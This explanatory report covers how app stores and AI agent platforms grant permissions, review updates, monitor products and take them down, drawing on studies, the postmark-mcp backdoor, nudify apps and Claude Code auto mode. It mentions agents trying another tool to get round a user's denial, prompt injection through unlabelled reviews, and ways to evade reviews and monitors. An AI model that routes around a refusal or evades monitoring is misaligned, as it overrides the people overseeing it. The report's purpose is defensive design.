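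These results depend on accurate labels. SPIDES treats everything on an unfamiliar website as untrusted, but on a site that the user trusts, it also trusts any text that the owner hasn't labelled. If a trusted shop forgot to label its customer reviews, anyone who wrote one could give the agent instructions. Few website owners have much reason to label their text today. A plugin directory is better placed to require labels, because it could refuse to list an MCP server until its developer had marked which of the server's results contain text from outsiders. Its reviewers could also test those labels with planted instructions before approving the plugin.

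## Granting permissions and declaring what software does

A sandbox blocks software from nearly everything, so useful software needs a way to get some access. On a phone, permissions provide it. Someone has to decide whether a budgeting app may use the camera, or whether an invoice agent may send mail. Phone makers first left nearly all such decisions to users, then gradually took over some of the riskiest.

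### Asking for everything at installation

Users of early Android phones granted an app's permissions only once, just before installing it. The developer listed the permissions the app needed, out of 134 in Android 2.2, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. The list mattered a great deal because Google did not yet review apps before publishing them.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether anyone read the list of permissions an app requests. They surveyed 308 Android users, then watched 25 people choose and install a coupon app on their own phones. They didn't tell these participants that the study was about security, since people often claim to be more careful than they are.

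In the survey, 17.5 percent of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 4 looked at the list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it existed. That sample is small, but the share who looked, about 17 percent, is close to the survey result.

Few people understood the list even when they were asked to read it. The survey asked each respondent what each of three permissions would let an app do. Only 8 of 302 people answered all three questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though just over half of the answers included at least one correct option.

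Google's wording caused some of the confusion. Android put the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty-five percent of people thought the permission let an app make calls, and almost as many (32 percent) thought it let the app charge their credit card.

Three of the participants who ignored the list said they used to read it. Around 90 percent of apps asked for some permission, so the warnings did little to help people identify which apps to avoid. Still, a fifth of the participants could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that this careful minority could warn everyone else through app reviews, which 71 percent of survey respondents had read before their last download.

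### Asking when an app needs access

iPhones ask the first time an app wants a certain kind of data, and Android has done the same since version 6. If the budgeting app asks for the camera when the user taps a button to scan a receipt, the reason is obvious. The user can also refuse one permission and keep the app.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) investigated whether asking users for permission once is enough in *Android Permissions Remystified*. They gave 36 people phones to use as their main phones for a week and recorded every time an app used a permission. The apps made 27 million requests, 75 percent of them when the user had no sign that the app was running. The screen was off in 60 percent of cases.

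Most requests were harmless, such as checks for an internet connection. But apps obtained location data, text messages or browsing history about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds, which is too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time. A single prompt, though, has to cover very different situations. For example, one participant was playing Solitaire when Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location.

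At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when apps had used sensitive permissions. The participants said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35 percent. For just over half of these, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. Their answers had no consequences for them, but in real use, refusing a request can break an app. Wijesekera and colleagues mention an earlier tool that withheld data or supplied fake data, which stopped a third of the apps tested from working properly.

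*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded the actual permission choices of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days each. Participants refused 16.7 percent of requests, less than half the share that Wijesekera and colleagues' participants said they would have blocked. Timing may partly explain the difference. Prompts usually appear while someone is using the app, but 180 of the 423 requests in the earlier study came from apps the participant couldn't see.

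Cao and colleagues' participants refused 26.9 percent of the requests they hadn't expected and 12.2 percent of those they had. They also refused 30 percent of microphone requests but only 15 percent of location requests. These differences suggest that they weren't answering at random. Their most common reason for agreeing was that they wanted to use a feature that needed the permission. Prompts at the moment of use therefore seem to engage people's judgement better than the old list did.

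That judgement can still be wrong. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which surveyed 1,559 people, found several common misunderstandings about these prompts. Developers can also influence how people answer. In Cao and colleagues' data, people refused 7.1 percent of requests when the app had first explained why it was asking, and 15.4 percent when it hadn't. The researchers didn't check whether the explanations were true, but they cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps, which found that many of the explanations gave an incorrect purpose.

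### Permissions that end

Newer versions of Android let users give apps access for a shorter time. Android 10 added an option to share location only while an app is in use, and Cao and colleagues' participants chose it for two thirds of the location requests they granted on that version. Android 11 added one-time permissions for location, the microphone and the camera. It also withdraws permissions from apps the user hasn't opened for several months.

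Many people want such limits. For 24 percent of the grants that Cao and colleagues asked about, participants said they would have preferred to give the permission temporarily. Automatic expiry also protects people who never look at their settings, and few people withdraw permissions themselves. Participants made only 8 percent of all their decisions in the phone's settings, and 40 percent of those withdrew a permission. That is about 1,150 withdrawals by 1,719 people in a month, or fewer than one each.

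None of this helps if an app can get the data without permission. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) ran apps on phones that monitored the apps' internet traffic, and looked for data that the apps had no permission to read. They found hundreds of popular apps and third-party components obtaining location data or unique identifiers without permission. Some took the data from places that Android had failed to protect. In other cases, an app that had permission passed the data to one that didn't.

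Reardon and colleagues reported the flaws to Google, which paid them a reward. A user who pressed "Deny" could not have known that the refusal hadn't worked. A better prompt would not have helped, because users needed Google to enforce the choice they had already made.

### Permissions that the store controls

Google itself decides which apps may ask users for certain permissions. In 2018 it announced a rule limiting when apps on Google Play can ask for access to call logs and text messages, and it began enforcing the rule in 2019. An app can now generally ask only if the user has made it their default app for calls or messages, or if Google accepts that it fits an exception. Text messages are especially sensitive because banks often send login codes that way.

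This protects people who would have agreed. In Cao and colleagues' study, participants in the United States refused 15.6 percent of requests to access text messages. If people treated a malicious app the same way, about 84 of every 100 would let it read their messages. Under Google's rule, the app shouldn't get to ask any of them. However, an honest developer with an unusual but useful idea has to persuade Google, even if users would gladly agree.

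Google says it prevented more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025. This is better evidence that the rules affect developers than that they protect users. Some of these apps may have been malicious, but others probably came from developers who carelessly requested more access than they needed, then dropped the request and got into the store. The figure also doesn't show how many apps with excessive access Google missed.

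Google applies a blunter rule outside its store. Play Protect can block the installation of an app that comes from a source such as a web browser or messaging app and requests certain permissions that fraudsters often abuse. Google tested this feature in Singapore and has expanded it to 185 markets and 2.8 billion devices. In 2025 the feature blocked 266 million attempts to install 872,000 different apps.

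That is about one blocked attempt for every 11 devices, though repeated attempts by the same person may be counted separately. Google hasn't said how many of the apps were harmless. Even so, an automatic block has an obvious advantage over a prompt, because a scammer on the phone can persuade a victim to press "Allow". Google also stops people from turning Play Protect off during a call.

### What developers say they do with data

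Once an app has data, users largely rely on the developer to tell them what happens to it. Apple's privacy labels and Google's Data safety section summarise what an app collects and why, but the developer fills them in, and they don't restrict the app as permissions do.

An auditor can run an app, record what it sends and compare the record with the label. If an app that claims not to collect location sends the phone's coordinates to its developer, the label is false. But a match doesn't prove that the label is true, because the app may send other data on another day.

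Custom GPTs are easier to check in one respect, because a builder who connects a GPT to an outside service has to list the pieces of information, or parameters, that the GPT can send. A weather service, for example, might have a parameter for the user's city. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared these lists with the privacy policies that builders had linked to.

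The researchers began with 343,122 GPTs and found 5,286 that connected to an outside service and had parameters they could reliably extract. They labelled 775 parameters by hand and used these to train a model that classified all 44,102 parameters. About 35 percent could carry sensitive or identifying information. This category was broad, and web addresses and the user's language made up a third of it, but it also included 779 parameters for passwords and 5,083 that could take a user's whole message or conversation.

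| Does the privacy policy cover the personal data the GPT can send? | GPTs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 792 | 15.0% |
| Partly, or only in vague terms | 2,258 | 42.7% |
| Not at all, or there is no working policy | 2,004 | 37.9% |
| The software couldn't process the policy | 232 | 4.4% |

Even the 15 percent figure looks too favourable. In Carrillo and colleagues' breakdown by type of data, at most 42 of the 792 GPTs with complete policies asked for any personal information. The other 750 or so seem to have passed because they collected nothing personal that a policy would have to disclose. Of the 398 GPTs that asked for an email address, only 13 had a complete policy.

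Much of this looks like carelessness or confusion. Hundreds of GPTs linked to Google's own privacy policy, and 142 linked to a Canadian government website. One builder asked for the user's original message and added an instruction to replace any names with asterisks, apparently expecting ChatGPT to do so. Carrillo and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent the full text, including names.

A store could catch many of these faults automatically, because both the parameter list and the policy are available before publication. OpenAI's current rules for plugins also address the largest problem. Tools may not ask for the full conversation or for extra information "just in case", and they must use the approximate location that ChatGPT supplies instead of asking for GPS coordinates. But checking the parameter list isn't enough, because an agent can put private information into an ordinary search box.

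*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that translates an agent's privacy policy into rules, checks the data the agent sends against them while it works, and can block a transfer. Zheng and colleagues found that many policies included nothing specific about protecting highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers. Many agents, including some that ran on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, would pass such numbers to outside tools. An agent can easily comply with a vague policy, so a compliance check needs some minimum rules that apply regardless of the policy.

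### Connecting an agent to an account

An agent often needs access to accounts more than to a phone's camera or microphone. The usual way to grant it is OAuth, a standard that lets one service use another without receiving the user's password. If the finance team from the previous section connected its mail to ChatGPT, it would work like this:

1. ChatGPT sends the user to the mail provider's own login page.
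2. The mail provider lists the rights that ChatGPT wants, called scopes. One scope might allow it to read mail and another to send it.
3. If the user agrees, the mail provider gives OpenAI a token, a kind of digital key that works only for those scopes.
4. OpenAI uses the token whenever the agent needs the mailbox, until it expires or someone revokes it.

Scopes are real limits, because the mail provider enforces them. If the token only allows reading, the agent can't send a message even if an attacker takes control of the agent. But as with Android's old installation screen, the user sees a list before doing any work with the agent, and agreeing once may cover thousands of later actions. A scope for sending mail also doesn't usually distinguish a reply to a supplier from a confidential file sent to a stranger.

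Companies can add narrower limits. According to OpenAI, administrators can allow an agent to read from a service but not change anything, or switch individual actions on and off. They can also restrict the details of an action, for example by letting the agent send mail only to addresses at approved domains. The model has information about the restriction, so it can explain to the user why it won't send a message elsewhere.

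Administrators have to be careful about actions a service may add later. If they enable all of a service's read and write actions, OpenAI also selects a setting that automatically enables new ones. This saves work, but it means the company has agreed to actions nobody there has seen. Administrators can instead choose to automatically enable only new read actions, or require approval for every new action. A person using an agent at home has no administrator to make these choices, so the defaults matter even more.

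### How carefully people approve an agent's actions

An agent can also ask for approval before each action. Claude Code originally asked before running most commands or changing files. This avoids the main weakness of scopes, since the user sees each action in context. But it can produce a great many prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

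The blog Hyrax, in its account of Anthropic's data, describes a test in which human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. These results are better evidence of carelessness than the fact that users reject only 3 percent of Claude Code's prompts, since most of the commands they're asked to approve are probably safe.

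Fatigue made testers worse at spotting dangerous commands, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they missed about 83 percent even early on. Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, users had approved a prompt that didn't tell them enough. For instance, a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script, but not the harmful code inside the script.

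In 80 of the reports, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. These cases show that people turn prompts off when there are too many, but they don't show that prompts fail to stop mistakes, because these users had no prompts to read. The reports also can't show how common such accidents are, because nobody files a report when an agent works properly.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust. People may approve out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure. This matters when an agent offers to remember the answer, because someone who chooses "always allow" after the twentieth prompt may only want the interruptions to stop.

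### Letting software approve actions

In August 2026 Anthropic made a different system, auto mode, the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Software called a classifier now makes most of the decisions about whether to allow or block an action. In the same test, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and did not get worse as sessions went on.

People therefore missed 910 dangerous commands and the classifier missed 116. Keeping the human prompts as a second check would add little. If people caught 13.6 percent of the 116, they would stop about 16 more, but they would also have to answer a prompt for every harmless command.

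Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more changes to their code. That difference could partly be because more productive programmers adopted auto mode sooner. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, but the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that a modest bias wouldn't reverse the result.

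The comparison is less informative about deliberate attacks. Every user of auto mode depends on the same classifier, so an attacker who discovers something it misses could use the same method against all of them, whereas different people make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, said the classifier might allow a risky action if the user's intention was unclear or if it had too little information about the user's systems. Anthropic recommended using auto mode in an isolated environment.

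Automated approval can also be hard for users to understand. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), they found that users often have to choose between repeated prompts and an automatic review whose reasoning they can't see. Users can instead write rules in advance, but a rule that made sense at the time may not suit a later task.

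### Labels that tell an agent when to ask

An agent can ask fewer questions if it knows which actions are risky. OpenAI therefore requires plugin developers to answer three yes-or-no questions about every tool on an MCP server:

- **Read-only:** does the tool only look things up or calculate, without changing anything?
- **Destructive:** could it delete or overwrite something, or do something else that may be irreversible?
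- **Open-world:** can it reach the public internet or arbitrary recipients, rather than only a private account or other limited space?

The answers for an invoice agent's tools might look like this:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an invoice in the company's account | Yes | No | No |
| Add a note to an invoice | No | No | No |
| Delete an invoice | No | Yes | No |
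| Search the web for a supplier | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send an email to any address | No | Yes | Yes |

Sending an email counts as destructive because the sender can't take it back. OpenAI also says that an action can be destructive even if it can be undone. The open-world label is useful because even a read-only tool can leak information. For example, an agent reveals the details of a confidential contract when it searches the web for them.

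These labels work more like privacy labels than like permissions. OpenAI's guidelines say the labels help the agent's own safeguards but don't grant permission or replace confirmation from a person. A developer could label a deletion tool as read-only, by mistake or on purpose, and the label wouldn't stop the tool from deleting anything. OpenAI no longer asks developers to justify their answers.

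Reviewers can use scopes to catch some false labels. If a developer labels all of a plugin's tools read-only but requests a scope that allows sending mail, a directory could reject the plugin until the developer removes the scope or corrects the labels. Even if reviewers missed the mismatch, a read-only token would stop a mislabelled tool from changing anything in the mail account.

### What to use instead of constant prompts

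The evidence doesn't show that prompts alone protect users. People use some judgement when a phone app asks for something unexpected, but they are poor at spotting a dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. Prompts should be rare and limited to things users can realistically judge. Wijesekera and colleagues similarly aimed to avoid phone prompts about access that users expect, don't mind or can reverse.

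Suppose the invoice agent sends 200 replies a day. Checking each one for ten seconds would take someone 33 minutes, and they would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. If a rule lets the agent reply without approval to suppliers the company already knows, and only 3 percent of replies go to anyone else, the person has six to check. They can take a minute over each and still save 27 minutes.

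How an agent should handle an action depends mainly on how often it happens and whether anyone can undo it:

| Action | Frequency | Can someone undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Constant | There is nothing to undo unless the data leaks | No prompt, but access only to the invoices folder |
| Save an attachment | Constant | Yes | No prompt, but a log and earlier versions of changed files |
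| Reply to a known supplier | Frequent | No | Fixed limits on recipients and attachments, and a short delay before sending |
| Write to a new address | Occasional | No | A prompt that shows the recipient, message and attachments |
| Delete a file | Occasional | Yes, if the agent first moves it to a recovery folder | No prompt for the move, but one before permanent deletion |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Rare | Perhaps not before a payment goes out | Approval by a second person, who checks with the supplier |

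The delay and the recovery folder make mistakes easier to reverse, so users don't have to prevent every one. When an action can't be reversed, the prompt should make that clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. A prompt should also describe the result, such as "permanently delete 340 files", instead of only showing the command.

Some tasks are too varied for fixed rules. A coding agent may run hundreds of different commands, and nobody can list all the safe ones. An automated reviewer makes more sense for such tasks, with a sandbox to limit the damage from the reviewer's mistakes. The user could also approve the overall plan first. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual prompts. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, although they may reject plans simply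 because they prefer to do the job another way.

If a user wants an agent to remember an approval, the approval should be narrow. ConLeash, a system described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses a decision only for the same tool and only when the tool's inputs fall within set limits. Approval to read files in one folder, for example, needn't extend to the rest of the computer. Approvals could also expire when the task ends, like Android's one-time permissions.

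A refusal should also cover every way of reaching the denied result. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task when a user denies a request. An agent stopped from deleting a file with one tool may try again with a different command, which effectively ignores the user even if the agent means no harm. The sandbox or the account's scopes should therefore enforce the refusal whichever tool the agent tries next.

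Plugin directories could also restrict permissions the way Google restricts access to text messages. OpenAI already says a plugin may request only the permissions it needs to function. For the most dangerous permissions, such as sending mail from a user's account or permanently deleting files, a directory could require the developer to show that the plugin's main purpose depends on them. A plugin that reads invoices then couldn't ask a tired user for permission to send mail.

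## Monitoring products after publication and controlling updates

When a user lets a plugin read invoices, the plugin usually keeps that permission after it changes. A store's approval has the same weakness, because the developer can later release an update, change the content the product fetches from a server, or turn on a feature that was inactive during review. Stores therefore have to control updates and keep checking products after publishing them.

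### How a phone app changes after approval

An update with new code is the easiest change to control, because Apple reviews it like the original app. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to give the reviewer a specific description of each new feature, and Apple rejects generic ones. The guidelines also ban hidden, dormant or undocumented features.

Apple lets an app download new articles or prices outside this process, but not code that adds or changes features. Rejection Decoder's *Guideline 2.5.2 rejection*, a commercial guide for developers, lists three common reasons for rejection under this rule: tools that update an app without going through the store, downloaded plugins, and remote switches that turn on features reviewers haven't seen. Honest developers also use remote switches, and banning them all would make some apps less safe. A bank, for example, might want to turn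 off a faulty payment feature within minutes.

When an app displays web pages, its content can't be clearly separated from its features, because a page can contain a whole program. A developer who replaces the page can change what the app does without altering the code Apple signed.

This happened on a large scale with "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photos. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a Wired report on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as language tutors, pet photo editors and workout coaches. Once installed, the apps contacted a server that controlled whether a hidden deepfake tool appeared. Apple told Wired that the apps had followed its rules at review and that their developers later replaced the web content. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps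 were part of a network* (2026).

Apple blames the developers, but its explanation also describes a weakness in its own checks. The investigators found that installing the app after clicking an explicit advertisement for it seemed to be one trigger for the hidden version. A reviewer who opened the same app from the store could see only the language tutor.

Repeated tests help if the server picks its targets at random. If it shows the hidden version to one visitor in ten, 20 separate tests have an 88 percent chance of finding it. But if it shows that version only to people who came from a certain advertisement, even a thousand tests from the store page would miss it. To catch this, Apple would have to look at how developers advertise their apps as well as the apps themselves.

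### Apple's October 2026 rule

Apple revised its guidelines on 16 October 2026, about two weeks before those reports. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) describes a year of embarrassing findings before the revision. In January, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified dozens of nudify apps on Apple's store. In April, it found that the store's search suggestions and advertisements were leading people to them.

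Apple's new guideline 2.5.19 bans apps that behave one way during review and another way after approval. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that developers who break it can lose both the app and their place in Apple's developer programme. Apple's rule on apps where users create or share content now also lists nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, among the problems developers must deal with. This gives developers a continuing duty, since most such images appear only after an app is on the store.

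Most of this was already forbidden. Rijo (2026) points out in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that Apple itself said it had long prohibited pornographic material and hidden features. Apple had also threatened in earlier guidelines to expel developers who tricked reviewers, and it was already removing apps that changed after review. A clearer rule may make it harder for a developer to dispute a removal, but it doesn't help Apple find apps that break it.

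Many nudify apps are easy to find. Three days after the rule change, too soon to judge its effect, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 of them across the two stores. The apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, an average of about 41 million each, so the list probably includes popular image tools with many innocent uses. Their popularity also makes them easier to monitor. At half an hour per app, one person could test all 135 in under two weeks.

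### Google Play Protect

Google rechecks apps on its store, and its Play Protect scanner also checks the apps on people's phones, including those installed from elsewhere. Google says it scans over 350 billion apps a day, counting each phone's copy of an app separately. That would average about 125 scans a day for each of the 2.8 billion devices that Google's fraud protection covers, which is probably close to one scan a day for every app on a typical phone.

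Frequent scans are useful because Google can learn something new about an app that hasn't changed. An app that looked harmless in March might turn out to contain malware that analysts first identify in May. Play Protect can then warn people who have already installed the app.

Play Protect can examine an unfamiliar app's code when a user installs it. In 2025 it identified 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play, or about 74,000 a day. Many are probably near-copies of each other, because an attacker can slightly change a file to produce one that scanners haven't seen.

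None of these numbers shows what share of malware Play Protect catches. An independent laboratory can estimate that by installing known malware on test phones and counting how many samples the scanner stops. It should also install harmless apps to count false alarms. The result depends heavily on the samples, because malware that has circulated for months is easier to recognise than malware from the past day. A test that ends at installation also does not measure whether the scanner catches apps that turn harmful later.

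Scanning also works best when the harm is in the app's code, because a developer can replace a web page on a remote server without changing the file on the phone.

### Alexa skills that changed after certification

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, had a similar problem before today's AI agents existed. When someone speaks to an Alexa skill, Amazon matches the words against a list of requests that the skill can handle. It then sends a structured message to a server, where the developer's code generates the reply that Alexa reads out.

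*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the study of some 90,000 Alexa skills mentioned earlier, found that Amazon required a new certification when a developer changed a skill's settings or list of requests, but not when the developer changed the code on the server.

The researchers published their own Alexa skill to demonstrate the danger. A developer could submit a skill that was able to receive sensitive information but never asked for it during certification. After approval, the developer could change the server so that Alexa asked users for that information, without changing the part Amazon had checked.

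Amazon's permission system couldn't prevent this, because users would give the information aloud. They would also have little reason to be suspicious, since Alexa reads every skill's replies in the same voice. The demonstration doesn't show that real developers were doing this. Amazon confirmed some of the problems and said it was working on countermeasures, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, where several of the researchers worked.

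OpenAI's plugin rules leave a similar gap, because a developer can change the code behind a tool without a new submission. OpenAI's daily scans could narrow the gap, but only if they call the tools and examine the output, because a server's behavior can change while its tool definitions stay the same.

Like phone apps, plugins can display web pages that change after review. OpenAI lets a plugin display pages from its server's own web domain, including complete editing programs. The developer has to explain what each page does and who controls the domain, but could replace the page the day after approval.

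OpenAI could respond by rerunning the test cases that developers submit at unpredictable times. It would need to use ordinary-looking accounts, because a dishonest developer would recognise the demo account they had supplied and could make the server behave well whenever anyone logged in to it.

### The postmark-mcp update

MCP servers that people download and run themselves can also turn malicious through an update. In 2025, an impostor posing as Postmark, a service that businesses use to send email, published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. According to Postmark, the impostor built users' trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added a backdoor that sent hidden copies of users' emails to an outside server.

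The change took one line of code, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*. The copied messages could include password reset links, which might let the attacker into other accounts. A sandbox would probably not have helped, because the program needed to send email to do its job.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the impostor took two days to build the version history that made the package look trustworthy. A long list of versions is therefore poor evidence that a developer is reliable, though the age of the project would be harder to fake.

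OSV, a public database of software flaws, listed the package as malicious on 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025), nine days after the bad version came out. The Stack reports about 1,500 downloads a week, which would mean roughly 1,900 downloads in that time. The number of victims could be much lower, since automated systems also download packages and some people may have fetched an older version.

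### When the provider changes the model

As with custom GPTs, a tutoring website's answers can change when the provider replaces the model behind it, even if the developer does nothing.

An average score can hide the effect of an update. Suppose the old and new models each answer 95 percent of the tutoring firm's test questions correctly. They may fail on the same questions, in which case pupils notice nothing. But if none of their mistakes overlap, then in a set of 1,000 questions the new model gets 50 wrong that the old one got right, even though the score is the same. The firm should therefore compare the answers one by one, at least for questions where a mistake could hurt someone.

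Developers can often postpone the change by choosing a fixed version of a model instead of a name that always points to the newest one. This gives them time to test, but the provider eventually retires old versions. Waiting is also risky if the new model corrects a dangerous fault in the old one.

### Pinning, signing and checking again

Choosing a fixed version is called pinning, and it works for downloaded software too. Anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would not have received the backdoor. Whether pinning helps depends on who holds the part that changes:

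| What changes | Does pinning help? | How someone could detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded package, such as postmark-mcp | Yes, until the user updates | Compare the new code with the old |
| Code on a developer's server, as with Alexa skills | No, because the user has no copy to keep | Repeat tests from ordinary accounts |
| A web page displayed in an app | No | Repeat tests, including from the app's advertisements |
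| The model behind an application | Yes, until the provider retires the version | Rerun the same questions and compare the answers |

Users who pin a version also miss security fixes. One compromise is to wait before installing ordinary updates but install urgent fixes at once. With postmark-mcp, a seven-day delay would have ended two days before the database warning, but a 14-day delay would have been long enough. Delays only work if someone examines new versions in the meantime, as the security firm Koi did in this case.

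Approval should also apply only to the exact file that a person or store has checked. Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities* describes a flaw that the security firm Check Point found in Cursor, an AI coding tool. Once a user had approved a harmless file, an attacker who could edit it could add a malicious command, and Cursor would run the command without asking again.

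A hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, can prevent this because even a small edit produces a different code. The tool stores the hash when the user approves the file and requests approval again if the file's hash changes.

A signature adds proof of who released the file. But it wouldn't have exposed the postmark-mcp backdoor as a tampered update, because the same impostor released both the clean and the backdoored versions. It would have helped only if users had checked whether the signing key belonged to Postmark, which had not yet published an MCP server on npm. A registry can make that check for everyone by verifying who owns a brand before it accepts a package under that name.

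Checking every update by hand would be slow, so a store needs to decide which ones a person should review. The size of a change is a bad guide to its importance. A corrected spelling mistake can go through automatically, but an update that adds a new recipient for data, as version 1.0.16 did, should go to a person even if it is only one line long.

### What a provider can see

After Apple approves a budgeting app, Apple doesn't see most of what people do with it. A company that runs an AI model, however, receives every request an application sends to the model and produces every answer. It can therefore watch for misuse while products are operating, including products that never went through a store.

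OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor use with automated classifiers, which sort text into categories such as ordinary homework help or attempted fraud. Depending on the category, the provider can block the answer, let it through but record a warning, or send the case to an investigator.

Checks that use little compute have to come first because of the volume of requests. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day and a small classifier flags 1 percent of them. A larger model examines those million requests and passes 10,000 of them (1 percent) to human reviewers. At two minutes per request, the reviews take 333 hours, which requires about 42 people working eight-hour days. Without the larger model, the provider would need about 4,200 people.

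Judging accounts rather than single requests also helps. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests, an honest developer who sends 1,000 will get about ten flags. If 200 of another developer's 1,000 requests are harmful and the classifier catches 80 percent of those, that developer will get about 168 flags. A reviewer can learn little from one flag but can easily tell these two developers apart by their totals.

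Some honest customers will still look suspicious. A security company may send hundreds of requests about malware because it is trying to stop malware. An investigator has to know what the business does before suspending such an account, which is one reason identity checks and monitoring work better together.

### Finding one abuser among a developer's customers

An account may belong to a company with thousands of users. The tutoring firm from earlier has 10,000 pupils. If each sends 20 requests a day, OpenAI receives 200,000 from one account. Fifty harmful requests from one pupil would be only 0.025 percent of that traffic, and the same classifier would produce about 2,000 false alarms among the rest.

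The firm can solve much of this problem by attaching an identifier to each request, such as a scrambled version of the pupil's account number. The average pupil would then have one false alarm every five days, while the abuser could have dozens in a day. OpenAI could ask the firm to block that pupil and leave the other 9,999 alone.

Identifiers depend on the developer's cooperation. A careless firm might send the same identifier for every user, and a dishonest one could invent new ones to make abuse look spread across many users. A provider could look for both patterns, for instance by questioning a business that claims 10,000 users but sends only one identifier. It could also require identifiers from large customers, since the most people can hide behind those accounts.

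Anthropic publishes counts of the accounts it bans, and OpenAI publishes reports on misuse it has disrupted. These have the same limitation as Apple's and Google's ban counts. It would be more useful for a provider to have outsiders misuse test accounts in agreed ways, then publish how many it caught and how long that took.

### What monitoring misses

A model provider can see what passes through its model but not everything that happens afterwards. In the postmark-mcp case, an agent would have used the tool to email a customer, and the tool would have returned a confirmation that the message was sent. The tool added the secret copy without passing it through the model. Postmark was better placed than the model provider to help users find the copies, and it told them to check their email logs.

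Monitoring can also put users' privacy at risk. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and arguments with their families, and many don't know which company's model an application uses. If the provider stores those conversations, an employee could misuse them, a thief could steal them or a court could order the provider to hand them over. A provider can reduce the risk by keeping ordinary requests only briefly, limiting which staff can read them and recording each time someone does.

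Some business customers, such as hospitals or banks, negotiate agreements under which the provider doesn't retain their requests. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives and block the worst ones, but an investigator who later becomes suspicious can't read the earlier requests. If the provider keeps only a count of warnings, it may know that an account had 50 yesterday but not whether they were false alarms. These customers could keep the records themselves and agree to investigate when the provider sends a warning.

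Short retention makes misuse especially hard to find when it is spread across several requests. A fraudster could ask for a polite payment reminder on Monday, a translation of it on Wednesday and a list of a company's suppliers on Friday. Each request looks like office work, but together they could be preparation for sending fake invoices. The classifier would need the whole week's requests to detect this, and even then it could easily fail to distinguish the fraudster from an accountant.

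Providers would catch more of these cases if they kept records for longer, but everyone would have less privacy. A provider could limit this loss of privacy by keeping requests for longer only from accounts that have already raised some suspicion. It would still see only part of the pattern if the fraudster used several accounts or several companies' models, and it would see none of the work done with an open-weight model on the fraudster's own computer.

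## Taking products down and disabling copies in use

When monitoring or a complaint reveals that a product is harmful, removing it from the store stops new people from getting it there. Protecting existing users may require deleting copies from their devices or shutting down a service the product needs, and either step can take away something they rely on.

### Four ways to stop a product

Suppose the budgeting app from earlier turned out to be stealing passwords. By then it could be on the store, on thousands of phones and in those phones' backups. There are four ways to act against it:

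| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting | New downloads from that store | Installed copies, and copies from other stores or backups |
| Blocking new installs | Installation from any source that the phone's software checks | Installed copies |
| Remote disabling | Installed copies on devices the company can reach | Stolen data and other changes the app has made |
| Cutting off a service | Every copy that needs the service | Anything that works without the service or can switch to another |

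A company can cut off a service even if it doesn't control the user's device. This option is especially important for AI products, many of which can't work without a model provider.

### How Google deleted DroidDream from phones

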